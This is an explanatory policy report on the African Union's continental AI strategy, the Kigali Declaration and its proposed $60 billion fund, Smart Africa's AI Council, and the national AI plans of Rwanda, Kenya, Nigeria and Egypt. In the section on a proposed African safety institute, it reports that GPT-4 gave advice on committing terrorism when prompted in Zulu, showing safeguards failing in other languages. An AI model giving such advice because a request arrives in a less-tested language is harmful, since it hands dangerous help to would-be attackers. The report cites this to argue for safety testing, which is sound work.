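# The African Union's Continental AI Strategy and the differing AI policies of African states

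## What the African Union's 2024 strategy says and what force it has

The African Union (AU) is an organisation of 55 African states based in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. In July 2024 their foreign ministers adopted a common plan for artificial intelligence (AI), the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (the Continental Strategy), which covers 2025 to 2030. In April 2025 most African states were listed as signatories of a declaration in Kigali, Rwanda, that promised a $60 billion AI fund. Individual governments have also written their own AI policies, and they address AI in international talks and in agreements with foreign partners.

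Four tests help show whether all this adds up to one African voice. Have all or most African governments accepted the same strategies and declarations? Do they share money and institutions? Are their national rules compatible? Do they agree on common positions before international negotiations start, and then defend them? Each test needs its own evidence, because governments could easily pass the first and fail the rest.

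### Who decides in the AU, and what binds a member state

The Assembly, the meeting of heads of state and government, makes the AU's most important decisions, according to the *AI Roadmap for Africa* from AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency. The Executive Council of foreign ministers is below the Assembly. Specialised committees each bring together the ministers for one field, and the committee for communication and information technology (ICT) handles most AI business. The AU Commission, the permanent staff and executive, drafts strategies and coordinates governments but cannot compel them. Much AU policy then passes through regional economic communities, blocs of neighbouring states such as the East African Community.

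The AU's Executive Council adopted the Continental Strategy without requiring member states to ratify it. A treaty, by contrast, binds a state only after ratification, which *Protocol Watch*, a guide to one AU treaty by the women's rights coalition SOAWR, describes as the act by which a state consents to be bound. To ratify, a government follows its own constitutional procedure and then deposits the signed instrument with the chairperson of the AU Commission. The strategy leaves member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domestication, the AU's word for turning a continental text into national policy or law, and a government that does nothing faces no penalty.

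The AU has a treaty in a neighbouring field, the Malabo Convention, which covers cybersecurity, personal data and electronic commerce. States that ratify it commit to aligning their laws with shared standards, as Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention* explains. The AU Assembly adopted the convention in June 2014, and it entered into force on 8 June 2023, thirty days after Mauritania deposited the fifteenth ratification. None of the continent's bigger powers had ratified it by then. EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* lists Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia among the states that had not.

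Little has changed since. The African Union's (2024) country-by-country list, dated 8 July 2024, shows 16 ratifications. Rwanda had ratified in 2019, Nigeria had signed in January 2024 but not ratified, and Kenya and Egypt had done neither. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still gives 16 in October 2025. The Youth Democracy Cohort, which campaigns for ratification, does not name the countries but puts the number at 20 "as of 2026", which would still leave out almost two thirds of AU members.

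Chatham House attributes much of the slow ratification of the Malabo Convention to its design. The convention covers three subjects in one instrument, while African states have generally passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection. States also differ in their definitions of cybercrime and their standards for evidence. A state may therefore have a working data protection law and still find the convention awkward to ratify, so slow ratification does not necessarily mean indifference. The AU was able to adopt the AI strategy for all 55 members at once partly because none of them had to change a law first.

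### From a request in 2019 to adoption in Accra

In 2019 the AU's ICT ministers, meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, asked member states to form a working group on AI. According to the strategy, the ministers wanted the group to study a common African stance on AI, a framework for building skills across the continent, and a think tank to assess joint projects. In November 2023 the ministers' committee approved a conceptual framework with the main elements of a strategy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework in early 2024 and told the Commission to speed up work on the strategy.

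The African Union Commission held open online consultations from 19 to 24 April 2024 on the benefits of AI, its risks, the capabilities Africa needs, and cooperation. Under the format set out in the African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024), each theme had a thirty-minute panel and an hour of questions and comments. Written submissions were due by 25 April. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), a version for validation, is dated 9 May.

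The ICT ministers endorsed the strategy unanimously at an online session on 11–13 June, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). The Executive Council adopted it in Accra, Ghana, on 18–19 July.

CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, criticised this process in *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU-AI Continental Strategy*. The paper credits the Commission with engaging experts from across the continent but finds that the views of the most vulnerable users got too little attention. A week of online panels was unlikely to reach those users, since by the strategy's own figure only 40% of Africans used the Internet in 2023.

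In the May draft, the African Union credits UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, with "Technical and Financial support"; in the final text, it acknowledges only technical support. UNESCO's tools appear throughout the strategy, including its Ethical Impact Assessment, a method for judging how an AI system affects people. The named contributors include officials from five African regional economic communities, the African Development Bank and Smart Africa, a separate alliance of governments on digital policy.

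### What the AU asks for

The Continental AI Strategy lists five focus areas in its executive summary: harnessing AI's benefits, addressing its risks, building capabilities, fostering cooperation and stimulating investment. The body of the text adds governance as a sixth. Fifteen action areas describe these in more detail.

Four of the fifteen concern the use of AI in public services, priority sectors, private firms and start-ups. The AU ranks agriculture, health and education first among the sectors. It wants a regional database of government AI uses and designated centres of excellence to collect what has worked. It also wants tax and intellectual property laws harmonised so that a start-up can sell the same product in many African countries. Another four deal with data and computing, skills, research, and the integrity of information. The AU's requests in these areas include model school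 curricula, retraining for teachers, shared regional pools of data, and lessons in spotting false content.

Two more action areas cover ethical principles and technical safety standards, one covers governance, and one covers investment. The last three cover cooperation among African states, in global AI governance, and with partners elsewhere. They include a reduced version of the common stance that ministers wanted in 2019. The AU now proposes a coordination mechanism overseen by the Commission, and workshops to build common positions before major global events.

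Many of the strategy's actions are modest compared with the problems they address, most clearly in computing. The African Union reports that Africa had 1.8% of the world's larger data centres in 2023, that the continent meets about a tenth of its own demand for data centre capacity, and that most countries lack powerful computers in their universities. In response, the strategy lists research on infrastructure needs, forums to encourage investment, and better sharing of data. It sets no target for the number of data centres or processors Africa should have by 2030. Much of the document is similarly unspecific, and its use of verbs such as "promote", "support" and "raise awareness" makes progress hard to audit, though it also makes the strategy easier to accept.

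### Governance: old laws first

The chapter on governance is more specific. The African Union's first step in governing AI is for governments to fully enact and enforce the laws they already have, and it names statutes on personal data, consumer protection, competition, cybersecurity, intellectual property, access to information and whistleblowing. A bank's automated loan decision, for instance, may already fall under data protection and consumer law.

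Under the strategy, governments should next look for harms that no existing law covers. The AU's examples of such gaps are protection for workers on digital platforms, standards for the AI systems that public bodies buy, and approval of AI as a medical device. New rules should be risk-based, with stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. The AU also wants independent national institutions that can enforce standards and give redress, along with public registers listing the AI systems in use, the groups they may affect and any incidents they cause. It wants the rules to suit local conditions and offers flexible models of legislation for states to adjust, so national rules may differ considerably.

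Two new bodies would operate above the national level. An advisory board would research governance approaches and give technical help to the AU and its members. A regional ethics board, independent of governments, would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems with the potential to impact African societies significantly".

This second proposal is the most far-reaching in the strategy, since it implies that some systems should pass a review before anyone builds them. It is also one of the least developed. The African Union does not set a threshold for "large-scale", explain what would happen if the board refused an application, or say whether a foreign company would have to apply. The last omission matters because, by the AU's own account, the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and India dominate AI development. If the board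 had authority only over African research groups, it would miss most of the large systems that Africans use. Extending its authority to foreign developers would require laws that only member states can pass.

### Safety, military AI and existential risk

The African Union's strategy uses "safety" in a sense closer to information security than to what AI researchers often mean by it, which is whether a capable model will do what its developers intend. In the strategy, a system is safe and secure if unauthorised people cannot get into it, it does not leak data, and any breaches are found and fixed quickly. The strategy also discusses the harm people do with AI, including fraud, disinformation, illegal surveillance and abuse of women and children. It groups threats as digital, political and physical, citing a British government paper on generative AI.

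When the ICT ministers endorsed the strategy in June 2024, Lesotho's minister, Nthati Moorosi, who chaired the committee's bureau, spoke of the "artificial intelligence alignment problem", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want. According to the African Union's account of the meeting, Moorosi said the world should consider Africa's needs and circumstances when it tackles this problem. The strategy itself has no section on alignment.

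The African Union raises the issue of autonomous weapons and describes in some detail one way AI could lead to war. An AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side raises its readiness, the other side responds, and each reaction seems to confirm the prediction. The AU proposes an expert group on peace and security, more African participation in global talks, and more research, but no ban or limit on autonomous weapons. Elsewhere it cites a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights that called on states to maintain human control over AI, but it does not include that demand in its list of military actions.

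The strategy mentions existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, only once. It says the AU Commission is to lead Africa's part in global debates on AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". This appears in the chapter on international participation, not the chapter on safety. The AU thus wants Africa to join international debates on existential risk, but the strategy does not say what African delegates should argue for.

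### Money and timetable

The African Union holds that AI development in Africa should rely mainly on African governments and companies, because only then will the continent control its own capabilities. The same passage describes financing from the African private sector as insignificant. Elsewhere the AU turns to foreign governments, development funds, companies and philanthropists for money and technical help, and it plans a regional fund for responsible AI that would combine these sources. This is consistent with relying mainly on African funding if outside money is only a temporary supplement, but readers can't check whether it is, because the strategy has no budget. It doesn't give a total cost, a cost per action or a contribution due from any state.

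The strategy set aside the rest of 2024 for preparation. Phase 1, in 2025 and 2026, covers governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising, training and the creation of the advisory board and centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and phase 2, the core projects, starts in 2028. Most of the visible work therefore falls in the last two or three years of the schedule. Progress at the end of 2026 is better judged by the institutions and documents of phase 1, since a shortage of finished projects by then would not indicate delay.

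### What the Commission has delivered by late 2026

The first item on the Commission's list was a five-year implementation plan that would allow for the large differences between member states. In 2025 the Ethiopian News Agency's *African Union Champions AI for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation* reported that the AU was supporting governments "through its five-year implementation plan". No public copy of the plan has been found. It may exist as an internal document, or the agency may have meant the strategy's timetable.

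The expert group on peace and security exists and is the clearest example of the strategy being carried out. On 13 June 2024, the day the ICT ministers finished their session, the AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts on the continent, met to discuss AI and asked the Commission for a high-level advisory group (AU Peace and Security Council, *Communiqué*, 2024). *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance*, from Amani Africa, a research organisation that follows the council, treats this group as the strategy's expert group. The Commission's department for political affairs, peace and security issued terms of reference in February 2025. The group has nine members on four-year terms, according to the Nigerian news site TheCable (*Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*), and must report every six months (African Union, *AU Advisory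 Group on AI*). Its chairperson, Samson Itodo, briefed the council's ministers in April 2026 (AU Peace and Security Council, 2026).

The strategy was only partly responsible for the group. The request for it came five weeks before the Executive Council adopted the strategy, from a council that had a secretariat to serve the group and regular meetings to hear its reports. Few of the strategy's other proposals started with that much support.

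The nearest known event to the annual conference on AI safety and security is a policy dialogue that the Commission held in Addis Ababa in May 2025 with the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank. Participants came from more than 40 African countries, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority as High-Level Dialogue Calls for Investment* (2025), and the organisers promised another edition during the AU summit of February 2026. However, the AU did not present the dialogue as the safety conference. Its theme was prosperity and collaboration, and the closing communiqué dealt mostly with infrastructure, data, skills and research.

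The status of the general advisory board and of the African AI readiness index, which is meant to track each country's progress, is unconfirmed. The advisory group on peace and security does not obviously fill the board's role, since the board is supposed to help with AI governance across the whole economy. Lerato Mataboge, the AU commissioner for infrastructure and energy, described the Commission's priorities in Kigali in April 2025, in a speech that the African Union published. She covered governance, skills, computing and investment but mentioned neither the board nor the index. This is weak evidence either way, because it was a short conference speech given early in phase 1.

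By April 2026 the AU had also named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as its champion for AI and digital health, according to ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace*. The role lets him keep these subjects on other leaders' agendas but gives him no power over their budgets.

The strategy is good evidence that African governments agree on aims for AI, since ministers endorsed it unanimously. CIPIT points out that the AU's development agency also has its own white paper and roadmap on AI, and expects each country to enforce the parts that suit its local needs. The strategy is much weaker evidence of commitment, because governments could accept it without spending money or changing laws. The Assembly also approved the Malabo Convention, but ten years later 39 of the 55 member states had not ratified it.

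## The Kigali Declaration, the proposed fund and Smart Africa's council

Unlike the Continental Strategy, the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence (the Kigali Declaration) of April 2025 includes a specific funding figure, $60 billion. It also endorses a new council to guide AI policy across the continent. Smart Africa, Qhala (a Kenyan technology company) and a Rwandan policy centre drafted the declaration and gathered support for it. The AU signed it, but the AU Commission did not produce it.

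### An alliance beside the AU

Smart Africa grew out of a 2013 summit in Kigali, where Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda, South Sudan, Mali, Gabon and Burkina Faso adopted its founding manifesto. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) reports that Smart Africa had 40 member countries by May 2025.

The alliance differs from the AU in its membership and leadership. Governments make the AU's decisions, while Smart Africa also gives companies and development partners seats on its board. According to Smart Africa's announcement, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (allAfrica, 2025), Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs the board, which includes 42 African heads of state, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, and the head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency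 for telecommunications. That leaves 13 AU members without a seat.

The AU and Smart Africa overlap. allAfrica's *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to Speak At Pan African Ai Summit* (2026) reports that the AU Commission and the ITU jointly chair Smart Africa's steering committee, and that the alliance describes itself as endorsed by the AU. Smart Africa had its own AI text before Kigali, the AI for Africa Blueprint. The Declaration's preamble lists the Blueprint straight after the Continental Strategy among the documents with which the signatories align themselves.

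### The summit of April 2025

The Global AI Summit on Africa took place in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025. Its hosts were Rwanda's ICT ministry and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda), a policy centre linked to the World Economic Forum. The Forum was also a partner and supplied speakers. C4IR Rwanda claims more than 2,000 delegates and at least 97 nationalities in *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025). The programme included Kagame, Togo's president, the chairperson of the AU Commission, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

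Kagame told the opening session that Africa "must not be just a market for AI but an active player" (Ochieng, 2025, *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*). The event also advertised Rwanda. The firm Yorktown Solutions distributed the summit's web page in the United States on behalf of the Rwanda Development Board, and filed it under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act.

The Gates Foundation supported the launch of the Declaration, according to Omilana's 2025 release, *Historic Declaration On Artificial Intelligence Launched At Global AI Summit On Africa*. The foundation also gave Qhala start-up money to help Smart Africa write a strategic plan for the new council, according to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*.

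Chinasa Okolo, a researcher on AI governance who took part, saw few representatives from the main funders of African AI, particularly European and North American development agencies. *AI is not Africa's savior* (Okolo, 2025) attributes their absence to Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Okolo also saw few AU employees apart from the Commission's chairperson and one commissioner, and took this as a further sign of tension. This is one participant's interpretation, and no agency has confirmed it. If it is right, the choice of Rwanda as host kept away some of the funders most able to finance the Declaration.

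### What the signatories promised

The Declaration has seven sets of commitments, some worded more strongly than others. The table separates what the signatories say they "shall" do from what they support. "Compute" means the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI systems.

| Area | "We shall" | Other wording |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Develop school and university curricula, strengthen PhD programmes, teach the public about AI | "We endorse" a scientific panel of African experts |
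| Data | Set up a framework for open datasets and open AI models, with shared formats and encryption standards | None |
| Compute | Deploy "sovereign" compute in every region, give universities and start-ups affordable access, build linked regional data centres | None |
| Market | Set up regional hubs for start-ups, adopt "Africa-first" purchasing | None |
| Investment | None, though the fund itself "shall invest" in infrastructure, companies, skills and research | A $60 billion fund "will be established" |
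| Governance | "Support" national policies in line with the Continental Strategy | "We support" a platform for sharing knowledge; "we will promote" cooperation, including on data flows across borders |
| Institutions | None | "We endorse" the Africa AI Council and "recognize" its strategic role |

The declaration's language is firmest on data centres, computing networks and doctoral programmes, which most signatories could not afford alone, and softest on governance, where each government could act immediately by changing its own laws. The ministers who signed therefore accepted large collective duties that no single state can carry out, and very few individual duties that critics could check.

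"Shall" is also weaker here than in a treaty, because the text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* has no ratification procedure, deadlines or penalties. It promises regional data centres without giving a number or location. Steve Mbego of CIO Africa called the document bold and comprehensive but "very, very fluffy in parts". A blog commentary, *The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence /La Déclaration Africaine sur l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2025), repeats this verdict with some sympathy, saying that a text of this kind inevitably includes a bit of everything. It also expresses hope that the declaration will give African states room to develop AI without larger powers dominating the field.

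### Who signed

Published counts of the signatories differ. Okolo reports that 49 of the AU's 55 member states signed, while Werner (2025), in *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund*, reports that all 55 did. Owili's *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund*, published by Kenya's state broadcaster, puts the number of African signatories at 54.

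The best-supported figure is 52 signatory states. The list that AI Expo Africa reproduces, crediting C4IR Rwanda, has 54 entries: 52 countries, the AU and Smart Africa. CIL (2025), the international law centre at the National University of Singapore, gives the same breakdown. The launch release also gives a total of 54 signatories including the AU, so the broadcaster probably took all 54 signatories to be countries.

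The three AU members missing from the list are the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic. No source explains why. Congo's conflict with Rwanda, the host, is an obvious possible reason, but Okolo's remarks concern funders and AU staff, not Congo's signature. Guessing at reasons is risky, because the organisers list Tanzania's education minister among the summit's speakers even though Tanzania is missing from the list.

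The 52 countries listed still represent a wide range of governments. They include Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which had left the West African bloc ECOWAS only months earlier, and Sudan, which was in the middle of a civil war. According to the Declaration, "ministers and officials, duly authorized" signed it, but the list names only their countries, so readers cannot tell whether a given country's commitment came from a cabinet minister or a civil servant.

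### The $60 billion

The Declaration has two sentences on the Africa AI Fund. The fund is to spend public, private and philanthropic capital on infrastructure, African AI companies, skills and research. The text does not specify any contributors, the share each source will provide, who will manage the fund or when it will start.

None of these gaps has visibly closed. News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) described the fund in January 2026 as existing largely on paper, with no funding formula and no public timetable. The article has errors, including listing Congo as a signatory, but its account of the fund agrees with the Declaration's text. No contributor, manager or payment was publicly known by early December 2026. A government may have made a private commitment, but a fund of this size could hardly operate without a known manager.

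Officials were divided from the start. According to News Ghana, a Senegalese official said in May 2025 that nothing concrete would happen before the next AU summit and complained that the governance plans lacked transparency. A Moroccan representative was more hopeful, saying that the fund had been costed. The Declaration gives the fund's total but no costing.

CIO Africa makes the optimistic case that Africa has built large shared financial instruments before, such as the African Development Fund and cross-border payment systems. However, the African Development Fund has a bank to run it and donor governments that replenish it at regular intervals, while the Africa AI Fund so far has neither.

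The proposed $60 billion is a one-time sum of about $41 for each of Africa's roughly 1.46 billion people. The Declaration gives no period for spending it, but over five years it would be about $8 per person a year. Microsoft alone planned about $170 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). That is nearly three times the proposed fund in a single year, though not all of it is for AI. The fund would still be about 300 times what African start-ups raised for AI in two years, which was a little over $200 million by News Ghana's figures. It could change what African universities and companies are able to do, though it would not make Africa one of the leading developers of AI.

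Governments are unlikely to provide most of the fund's money. News Ghana cites the African Development Bank's estimate that public debt averaged 66% of GDP across the continent in 2024, with more than 20 countries in debt distress or at high risk of it. The continent's annual funding shortfall for infrastructure such as power and roads, at $68–100 billion, is larger than the entire AI fund.

Private investors could supply more money, but they favour some countries over others. Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received over 83% of funding for African AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025, according to figures that AU commissioner Lerato Mataboge gave in Addis Ababa. A fund distributed in the same way would mostly benefit these four. Okolo fears more generally that a push to make Africa a "major AI player" could benefit the larger economies and leave smaller ones further behind. African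 states would therefore find it much harder to agree on a rule for dividing the money than to agree on the Declaration.

An April 2025 analysis on allAfrica described the proposed $60 billion fund as part of an effort to lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year by 2030. The summit programme gives the same two figures as possible effects of AI adding $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy. They are forecasts about AI in general, and nobody has shown that the fund would produce these results.

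### Other money, easily confused with the fund

The AI 10 Billion Initiative is one of several newer schemes with similar names and round figures. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched it at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026. In October a UNDP delegation spent three days at the bank's headquarters in Abidjan to move the scheme "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that work is to start in five countries. The initiative is ahead of the Kigali fund because it has a development bank behind it, but the 10 billion in its name is a target rather than money it already holds.

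The other $10 billion is only a proposal. *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, suggested an Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund of that size in November 2026, to anchor a wider $50 billion. The United Arab Emirates is also backing a $1 billion initiative for AI in African education, agriculture and infrastructure, according to Njaaga's *UAE commits $1 billion to AI projects in Africa*. It would be a mistake to add any of these to the Kigali fund or count them as its first instalments. If anything, they suggest that people with money or ideas for African AI are setting up new initiatives instead of waiting for the fund that 52 states endorsed.

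### The Africa AI Council

The council has made more progress than the fund. Njoya (2025) reports in *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council* that Smart Africa's steering committee approved the council in Kigali and that the alliance announced the decision on 3 April 2025, the day before the Declaration. The Declaration then endorsed the council "under the leadership of the Smart Africa Steering Committee". Smart Africa had 40 member countries that spring, so at least 12 of the 52 signatory states were not members of the alliance whose council they endorsed.

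Smart Africa had planned to present the council's members at the summit, but the board did not formally establish the council and publish the names until November. Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the ITU chose the members from what Smart Africa says were more than 400 applications.

Seven of the 15 members of Smart Africa's council are ICT ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. Egypt, South Africa and Ethiopia, three of the continent's largest economies, have no minister on the council. The eight independent members come from Google, Microsoft, the telecoms company Orange, the Gates Foundation, the AI company InstaDeep, the Masakhane African Languages Hub, the University of Pretoria and a Tunisian technology publication. The council makes recommendations, which governments do not have to follow.

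The company seats are the most debatable part of this design. In discussing the summit, Okolo observed that technology companies have strong incentives to present AI as the answer to Africa's problems, because African governments may be their largest potential customers on the continent. That concern applies more strongly to a council that advises those governments. For example, Google and Microsoft could lose contracts if ministers took the commitment to "Africa-first" purchasing seriously, yet employees of both companies help advise on markets and governance. Smart Africa's announcement of the council does not mention any rule requiring members to recuse themselves when their employers' interests are at stake.

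There is a reasonable case for including the companies on the council. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, put computing power first when explaining the council's purpose at the Internet Governance Forum session *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025). Large companies own much of the world's computing power and know what it costs to build. They hold only three of the council's 15 seats, and the council cannot make law. Tech and Biz's *Microsoft's Akua Gyekye Elected to Inaugural Africa AI Council* reports that Gyekye called the selection rigorous, although a successful candidate is not a neutral judge. These are good reasons to consult companies but weaker reasons to let their employees help write the advice. Published rules on conflicts of interest would partly answer that objection.

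The council first met in January 2026. Members discussed a roadmap, a calendar of meetings and possible technical working groups, according to Algerian Radio's *Zerrouki Appointed Member of the African Artificial Intelligence Council* (2026). They first met in person in March, alongside a mobile industry trade fair in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but no specific decision.

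By December the council had six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. On 1 December Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective to support the groups, in which officials, researchers and company leaders will work on one narrow question at a time. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) gives no dates for work on the first question and mentions no finished recommendation from the council. A year after its creation, the council has had no known effect on policy.

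The Africa Public Interest AI Council, which appeared in October 2026, is separate from Smart Africa's council despite the similar name. According to Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, it also plans to advise governments, on matters such as public participation and local languages.

### A proposal for safety work

None of the six working groups has safety in its title. In a May 2025 paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Wiaterek and colleagues had urged the council to convene a temporary group of African experts immediately. The group would agree on a regional position on AI safety and security and represent the council abroad. The council would then call for a permanent task force to test whether AI systems used in Africa meet safety standards and to research how the risks differ locally.

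Part of their argument for a shared African safety institute is that language models work less well in many African languages than in English, and that their safeguards can fail in those languages. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. Developers who test mainly in English may miss such failures, so African testers would find problems that others do not. The rest of the argument concerns cost and speed. Few African governments could staff a safety institute soon, but a shared one could start work while national bodies are being set up.

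Kenya was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, so Wiaterek and colleagues overstate the case when they describe Africa as excluded from it, although Kenya's seat does not represent a regional position. The task force's lack of authority is a harder problem. It is supposed to ensure that models meet its standards, but the council that would call for its creation can only make recommendations. Unless governments gave the task force legal powers, it could publish test results and warn buyers but could not keep an unsafe system off the market. Wiaterek and colleagues expected the council to avoid positions that favour heavy regulation, given its focus on innovation.

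### How far a pledge counts

CIO Africa expects the council to ensure that Africa speaks with one voice on AI. The Declaration offers some support for that hope, because 52 governments, including several that agree on little else, allowed their names to appear under the same aims. It is much weaker evidence that they will jointly fund those aims. No state owes the fund a stated amount, so a government that contributes nothing has not broken its word. A named manager and a first deposit from even a few governments would be stronger evidence of African unity than the other signatures are.

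## How the plans of Rwanda, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt differ

When the AU adopted the Continental Strategy in July 2024, six member states had a stand-alone national AI strategy. By late 2026 about 17 did. That figure comes from a table in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which uses information up to April 2026. (The OECD is a policy organisation whose members are mostly rich countries.)

Part of the rise comes from a difference in counting. By the dates in the same table, eight African countries already had a strategy at the end of 2023. The OECD also lists Lesotho twice, once as having adopted a strategy and once as still working on it. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) compares nine African countries and treats Algeria's strategy as a draft, though the OECD counts it. It also counts a Moroccan roadmap that the OECD leaves out. Depending on such choices, the total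 is between 15 and 18, so at least two thirds of AU members have no national strategy. One of them is South Africa, whose government withdrew a national AI policy that turned out to cite nonexistent sources.

Rwanda, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt are therefore not typical, but comparing them can help show whether governments that do make plans are heading in the same direction, as the AU hoped when it urged them to "accelerate the domestication" of its strategy.

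### Rwanda and Egypt: early plans, no AI bill

Rwanda's National AI Policy dates from 2023 and Egypt's first strategy from 2021, or 2020 according to the OECD. Both came before the AU strategy, so neither could have followed it. Egypt issued a second edition in 2025 that runs to 2030, while Rwanda's 2023 policy remains its main text.

Egypt and Rwanda have both placed responsibility for AI near the top of government. Egypt's ICT minister chairs the National Council for AI, Quantum Computing and Emerging Technologies, which operates under the Cabinet. According to Buza and Taha, the council oversees the strategy and recommends technical, legal and economic measures. In its AI policy, Rwanda announced a Presidential Council on AI to advise the government and companies, and its Cabinet has since approved a National AI Agency. Because the agency's job is to promote the development and use of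 AI, it would be an awkward choice if Rwanda later needs a regulator.

Egypt has gone furthest of the four in treating AI as something the state should own. It has developed Karnak, an Arabic large language model that the OECD reports is already used to process government documents and support public services. Karnak is meant to be open-weight, so that local companies can download and adapt it. The OECD also credits Egypt with funding wider access to computing, investing in data centres, and providing AI training in schools from grade 4.

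Rwanda and Egypt have so far preferred guidance to legislation for managing AI risk. Rwanda has national AI ethics guidelines. Egypt has a National AI Governance Framework and a Centre for Responsible AI, which helps develop policy. Rwanda is stricter than Egypt about where data is kept. Its 2021 data protection law requires companies to store personal data in the country unless the regulator authorises storage abroad.

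### Kenya: a costed plan without the money

The *Kenya AI Strategy 2025-2030* (Government of Kenya, 2025) sets out Kenya's aim to become Africa's leading hub for "model innovation". Its three pillars are infrastructure, data and research. The government followed it with an implementation roadmap (Government of Kenya, 2026), which Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* dates to 31 December 2025. The roadmap adds plans for a national computing platform, a national data governance system and a Kenyan large language model.

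The roadmap is mostly about equipment. It has 26 pages on data centres, optical fibre, internet protocols, 5G and network security, and five on governance. Its case studies are all from outside Africa, covering the United States, Germany, China, Singapore and India.

Some of the roadmap's numbers are hard to believe. It projects that the digital economy will contribute 9.24% of Kenya's GDP in 2025 and cites estimates that this could exceed 30% by 2030. It also reports that the ICT sector grew by 10.8% a year over the past decade. Even if the digital economy grew at that rate for five years and the rest of the economy did not grow at all, the digital share of GDP would reach only about 14.5%.

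Kenya puts the cost of its strategy at 152 billion shillings, or about $1.18 billion. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) calls a similar sum Kenya's "budget". That term is too strong, because The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* describes the sum as a cost that the government has yet to fully work out how to finance.

The safeguards in Kenya's strategy are data sovereignty, cybersecurity and ethical oversight, so much of its focus, like the AU's, is on protecting data and systems from people. Data sovereignty could also affect trade. Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030* warns cloud and telecoms companies that the strategy, though not binding, could lead to requirements to keep data in Kenya or to restrictions on public purchasing.

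### Nigeria: many announcements, few budget lines

The final version of Nigeria's strategy is best dated to September 2025, when the communications ministry published the text for 2025 to 2029. About 120 experts drafted the strategy at a workshop in April 2024, and the government released a draft that August (Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, 2024). The minister, Bosun Tijani, announced its launch in April 2025, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (2025). Six months after the final text was published, Emenike (2026), in *Tijani*, still expected "final approval" from the National Assembly within weeks. The strategy is non-binding, so a vote in parliament would add political weight but no legal duties unless lawmakers also passed a bill.

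Nigeria's targets are unusually specific. According to *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, the government wants to give AI skills to at least 70% of the workforce aged 16 to 35, half of them women, and to cut unemployment by five percentage points. It also plans high-performance computing centres and clusters of AI facilities that run on clean energy. The government acknowledges that Nigeria spends about 0.2% of GDP on public research and development, against a global average of 2.2%.

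Nigeria's communications ministry leads its AI policy, and the ministry's technology agency, NITDA, runs a national AI centre set up in 2020. The national strategy would add an independent regulator, an ethics expert group and a framework for managing economic, ethical, societal and technical risks. It also cites the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by governments on the dangers of the most advanced AI models.

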